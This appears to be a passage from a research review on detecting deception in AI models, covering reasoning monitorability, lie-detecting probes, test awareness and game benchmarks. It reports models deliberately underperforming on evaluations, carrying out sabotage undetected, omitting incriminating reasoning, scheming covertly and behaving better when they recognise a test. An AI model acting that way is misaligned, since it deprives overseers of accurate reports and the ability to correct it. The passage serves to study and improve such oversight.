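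The reasoning of newer models may reveal less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected.

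OpenAI points out that most of these findings come from tests in which Astra was instructed to evade monitoring, so they are evidence of what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but if the flags came from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, Astra may have received fewer partly because it wrote less that the monitor would notice.

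Deliberate underperformance also makes capability tests less reliable. A low score could result from a poor scaffold, too small a budget or a model that isn't trying, and the model's reasoning might not reveal that it isn't trying.

OpenAI concludes that evaluators need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning, but Tomek Korbak, a member of its technical staff, is quoted in The Stack as saying that they don't yet have an equally good replacement. Design choices may make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation without writing out more reasoning. The safety experts in the article worried less about Astra than about later models that might take the technique further. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning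 readable. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's system card, OpenAI claims that the technique had little or nothing to do with Astra being harder to monitor, but the commentator has doubts.

### Looking inside the model

One alternative is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state instead of its words. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement the model had reason to know was false. Some came from deception games played with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's Among Us code. They trained probes on these transcripts, then used the probes to monitor agents that had a coding task and, in some runs, instructions to complete a hidden second task.

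After each of the agent's steps, the code adds a question, such as whether the agent did anything the user hadn't asked for. It fills in the agent's answer once as "Yes" and once as "No", then compares the probe's scores for the two. If the agent has been working on the hidden task, "No" is a lie, and the probe should score it higher.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probes with language models that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. Their measure is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful step a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

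| Set of tasks | Best probe | Best text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The gaps are small, but the probes cost far less to run. The comparison doesn't show that probes beat a monitor that can also read the agent's reasoning. One of the main comparisons leaves out Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models because they blocked too many requests.

Evaluators who read only a model's text can miss lies about hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having a certain goal, though one of them had it and was lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts looked the same, so a reader could only guess which model was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Even at these rates, if only one denial in 100 were a lie, about three-quarters of the flagged denials would be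 honest.

The probes look only for statements that a model believes to be false. This narrow definition would leave out most of the deception in Four Bridges, where informed players mostly kept quiet or steered others towards the deadly room. A follow-up question might help here too. If the code asked the informed player whether it had shared everything it knew, a player that had kept quiet about the room would be lying if it answered "Yes", and the probe could detect that lie. The existing results don't show whether this would work in a game. Only 5.5% of the training transcripts contain any reasoning, and most of the situations in them are artificial.

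### Models that recognise a test

Reasoning made several models more honest in written dilemmas, but evaluators need to know whether a model would behave as well outside the test. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, by the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that GPT-5 reasoned in 48% of samples about how its behaviour would be graded. In 14%, it showed awareness that the test was about alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend. Apollo Research therefore can't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in these tests than in deployment.

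Across all of Apollo Research's test environments combined, GPT-5 took fewer covert actions when it mentioned being tested for alignment. Differences between the environments explain this pattern, so it doesn't prove that recognising the test improved GPT-5's behaviour. For example, in an artificial-looking environment, GPT-5 might mention testing more often and also have less reason to act covertly. Pooling those results with results from a more realistic environment would then produce the correlation even if the remarks had no effect on what GPT-5 did.

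A joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research raises the same concern about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, models often became more aware that they were being evaluated, which can reduce visible scheming without changing the underlying aims.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often the model's reasoning mentions grading, rewards or monitoring, which it calls "verbalized metagaming". It uses "oversight gaming" only for cases in which the model acts on such thoughts in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. In a revision six days after publication, OpenAI stresses that the metagaming measure covers only what the model writes. A model that leaves more out of its reasoning could therefore score lower without being any less aware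 of the test. In the same revision, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in every setting.

A model could also behave worse because it recognises that it's in a game. If it thinks it's playing a party game such as Werewolf, it may lie freely, as people do, and still be honest with users. When a prompt tells players to maximise their score, thinking about the score is part of the task.

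To separate these effects, an evaluator could run the same dilemma with and without signs that it is a test or a game, and with the model's thinking on and off. If thinking improved behaviour only when those signs were present, the improvement would be a poor predictor of how the model behaves in deployment. An equal improvement without them would be better evidence, although the model might have recognised the test from something the evaluator overlooked.

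### Reasoning models as judges

Developers also use language models to monitor other models. The game studies don't establish that reasoning helps a monitor notice contradictions it would otherwise miss, though it might. Frontier models had an advantage at deceiving in Among Us but not at detecting deception, and GRAIL's success in Avalon came mainly from its probability graph.

Changing the judge's instructions can have opposite effects on different data. *AVCORP* tried two prompts on an untrained Qwen3-8B. One did twice as well as the other on synthetic Avalon games but half as well on games between humans. An evaluator who had tested the judge only on synthetic games would have chosen the worse prompt for human games.

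*Telling FIBS* shows that language models used as text monitors can be very good judges even without seeing the other model's reasoning. But those monitors look for actions that don't belong to the assigned task, which may be much easier to recognise than a lie about one's identity. A Werewolf who accuses an innocent player writes much the same words as a mistaken Villager.

A fair test would have one judge model assess the same transcripts with no thinking, a little thinking and a lot. The transcripts should include many honest statements that look suspicious, and the results should report false alarms separately from missed lies. If longer thinking only made the judge more suspicious, it would catch more lies but also reject more true warnings. In Four Bridges, players who doubted an honest warning often walked into the deadly room.

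### From game scores to conduct in deployment

Costarelli and colleagues make a good case for using games as evaluations. Strategic reasoning involves other agents whose interests may conflict with the model's and may not be fully known, and games create such situations directly. The researchers also argue that a benchmark with opponents is hard to saturate because the opponents can improve too. Hidden-role games make deception easier to detect, because the game's code records who is lying, while in deployment someone usually has to find out.

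Risk is harder to measure, however, when the opponents also improve. Bradley-Terry ratings compare models only with each other, so if every model became a better strategist by the same amount, the gaps between their ratings would not change. Evaluators who want to track risk over time need some opponents that never change, such as an equilibrium program or a fixed group of older models.

Costarelli and colleagues also warn that a careless or malicious developer could use GameBench to train a model to be more strategic. They recommend that developers keep such games out of their training data. A model trained on the benchmark would score higher, but its score would be weaker evidence of how it acts in unfamiliar situations.

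Even a clean score measures skill, but a model's conduct also depends on how it tends to use that skill. GPT-6 Astra ranked first in GENSTRAT's card games, yet OpenAI reports that it is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. One model can't establish a general pattern, but this example shows that a high strategic rating shouldn't count as evidence of bad conduct. A model that plays cards badly may still mislead a user who has no reason to check its answer, so a low rating doesn't guarantee good conduct either.

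There is some evidence that training on games carries over to other tasks. Stratagem's training on three simple games improved a small model's results in mathematics and programming. In *Telling FIBS*, probes trained partly on deception games could detect sabotage by coding agents, but the games were a small part of the data, and the probes might have done just as well without them. Both results concern the skills of models or probes, so they don't show that a model's behaviour in Among Us predicts how it will treat users.

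Researchers could test that prediction by scoring a group of models on how often each deceives others without being asked to in games like Four Bridges, then counting how often the same models mislead users or hide actions in realistic work tasks. The work tasks should look as little like a test as possible. The comparison would have to account for general capability, because a more capable model may do better on both measures for reasons unrelated to honesty. It would also need many models, because a correlation across only 12, as in the Minecraft study, is too uncertain to support a decision about whether to release a model.
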